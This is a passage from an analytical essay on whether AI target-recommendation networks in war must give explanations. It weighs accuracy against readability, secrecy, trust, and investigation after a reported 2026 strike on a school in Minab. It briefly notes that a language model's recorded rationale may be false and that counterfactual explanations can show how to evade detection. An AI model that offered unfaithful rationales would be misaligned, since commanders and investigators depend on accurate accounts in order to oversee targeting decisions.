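Under the precautions rule in Article 57(3) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker who can choose between several military objectives with a similar military advantage must select the one expected to endanger civilians least. A lawyer may therefore have to ask why the attacker chose one objective rather than another. The United States has not joined the protocol and has said that this duty is not absolute. For states that have joined, the answer must compare the danger to civilians, and an account of the network's calculation may not do that. If the network ranked the options by distance and fuel, a perfectly faithful explanation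 of its ranking would show that it had not considered that danger.

Sullivan's argument shows that an officer needs reasons, but those reasons do not always have to come from the network. The argument is strongest when the network's output is the main evidence, when a single score combines several legal judgements, or when the officer cannot tell what to check.

### Accuracy, secrecy and trust

Supporters of unexplained networks can appeal to the same rules. If an opaque network identifies military objectives more accurately than any readable alternative, using it might spare civilians, and the duty to take precautions would then favour it. Whether readable models are less accurate is disputed, but suppose an opaque network makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and a readable one makes 40. Even if reviewers caught none of the opaque network's mistakes, the readable network's explanations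 would have to help them catch more than half of its 40 for it to lead to fewer wrong approvals.

Civilian experiments suggest that this condition is hard to meet. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people with the richer interface overrode only 35.4% of wrong advice. At that rate, people would fail to override about 26 of the readable network's 40 mistakes, more than the opaque network's 20. Requiring explanations could therefore lead to more deaths if it forced an army to use a worse network.

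That conclusion holds only if the figure of 20 is still accurate in war. The Air Force's experimental program was usually wrong under new conditions, despite its high confidence. If unfamiliar terrain raised the opaque network's mistakes from 20 to 300, its advantage would disappear. The army could have learned of this risk beforehand from a test that exposed the network's reliance on the ground. An army can also sometimes have both explanation and accuracy, because engineers can apply counterfactuals and patching to the more accurate network before anyone uses it. The accuracy argument is a good reason not to require readable models everywhere, but developers should still investigate opaque ones.

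Explanations can also conflict with secrecy, because they can reveal which sensors or intelligence sources contributed to a recommendation. A counterfactual explanation can be worse, because describing the smallest change that makes a network miss a vehicle also shows how to hide one. Contractors may also want to protect their designs.

These are good reasons to restrict who receives an explanation, but less convincing reasons not to produce one, since armed forces already handle secret intelligence by limiting access to it. The directive's phrase "relevant personnel" allows for this, and a cleared engineer could examine a network and give operators a short warning that omits the sensitive details. An operator may still lack clearance for the one source that decided the ranking, and an allied officer may have to approve a strike based on software that another country will not let them inspect.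 Secrecy also weakens the accuracy argument in public debate, because outsiders usually cannot see the test results behind a claim that a network is accurate.

One argument against requiring explanations is that soldiers already rely on many things they cannot explain. A pilot uses satellite navigation without knowing the equations, and a commander may act on the judgement of an experienced analyst who cannot fully say how they recognised a vehicle. On this view, people should come to trust a network in the same way, through its long record of being right. Requiring explanations could even do harm by making people trust a program more than they should.

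Satellite navigation is a poor comparison for a ranking of targets because engineers understand how it works and a pilot can check a position against a landmark. A ranking often has no known right answer, so a record of success is hard to build. A human analyst is a closer comparison, since people's accounts of their own reasons can also be wrong. But a commander can question an analyst, assign a second one and hold either responsible. The trust argument is right that an explanation should not by itself increase anyone's confidence. A record of success should increase confidence only for the tasks and conditions it covers, and a new version of the network needs a new record.

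### Review after an attack

After an attack, investigators usually need to establish whether the officer acted reasonably and, separately, why the program recommended what it did.

Commanders' legal responsibility for a decision depends on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Investigators therefore need to know what the screen displayed, what other evidence the officer had and how long the review lasted. They can get all of this from stored records. An explanation of the network produced three weeks later cannot show that the officer should have known about the shortcut, but it may shift investigators' attention to the developers who failed to find the shortcut, or to the officials who approved the system without a suitable test.

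To explain the recommendation itself, investigators need to rerun the network, so the armed force must have kept the exact weights, the inputs as the network received them and the scores of the options it rejected. With these, an engineer could compute the score margin, search for counterfactuals and patch internal values long after the event, so nobody has to write down a reason at the time of the attack. If the system saved only a language model's rationale, investigators would have an account that may have been false from the start. For an agent built on a commercial language model, investigators would also need a record of its full instructions, the files it read and any random choices, and the company would have to keep that version of the model available.

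Kelly's bill would also create a central collection of incident reports, modelled on those in aviation. It would include cases in which an AI system selected a target contrary to the commander's intent, even if nobody attacked the target. A single wrong recommendation may have many causes. If 30 reports described wrong recommendations and 28 of them involved the same kind of terrain, engineers would have reason to test whether that terrain was causing the errors, and they could do so before the fault contributed to an attack.

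The strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, shows how much depends on records outside a network's internal layers. The strike, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, killed more than 100 people, many of them children, according to Iranian officials. In March, The New York Times reported that the preliminary findings of an American military inquiry attributed the strike to the United States and to out-of-date target data, since the school building had once been part of a neighbouring military base.

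Public reports have not established whether a neural network had any part in the mistake. The American military used Maven in the campaign, but that does not show that the software proposed this building, ranked it or influenced the person who approved it. If the preliminary account is right, the most useful facts would be stored attributes: when someone last verified the entry, which image they used and who carried it forward into the target list. If a network had received the entry as current, a contrastive explanation of its ranking would not have revealed that the entry was old. If investigators find that a network did rank the building, they would still need to learn whether it had access to newer images that showed a school, and how those images affected its score.
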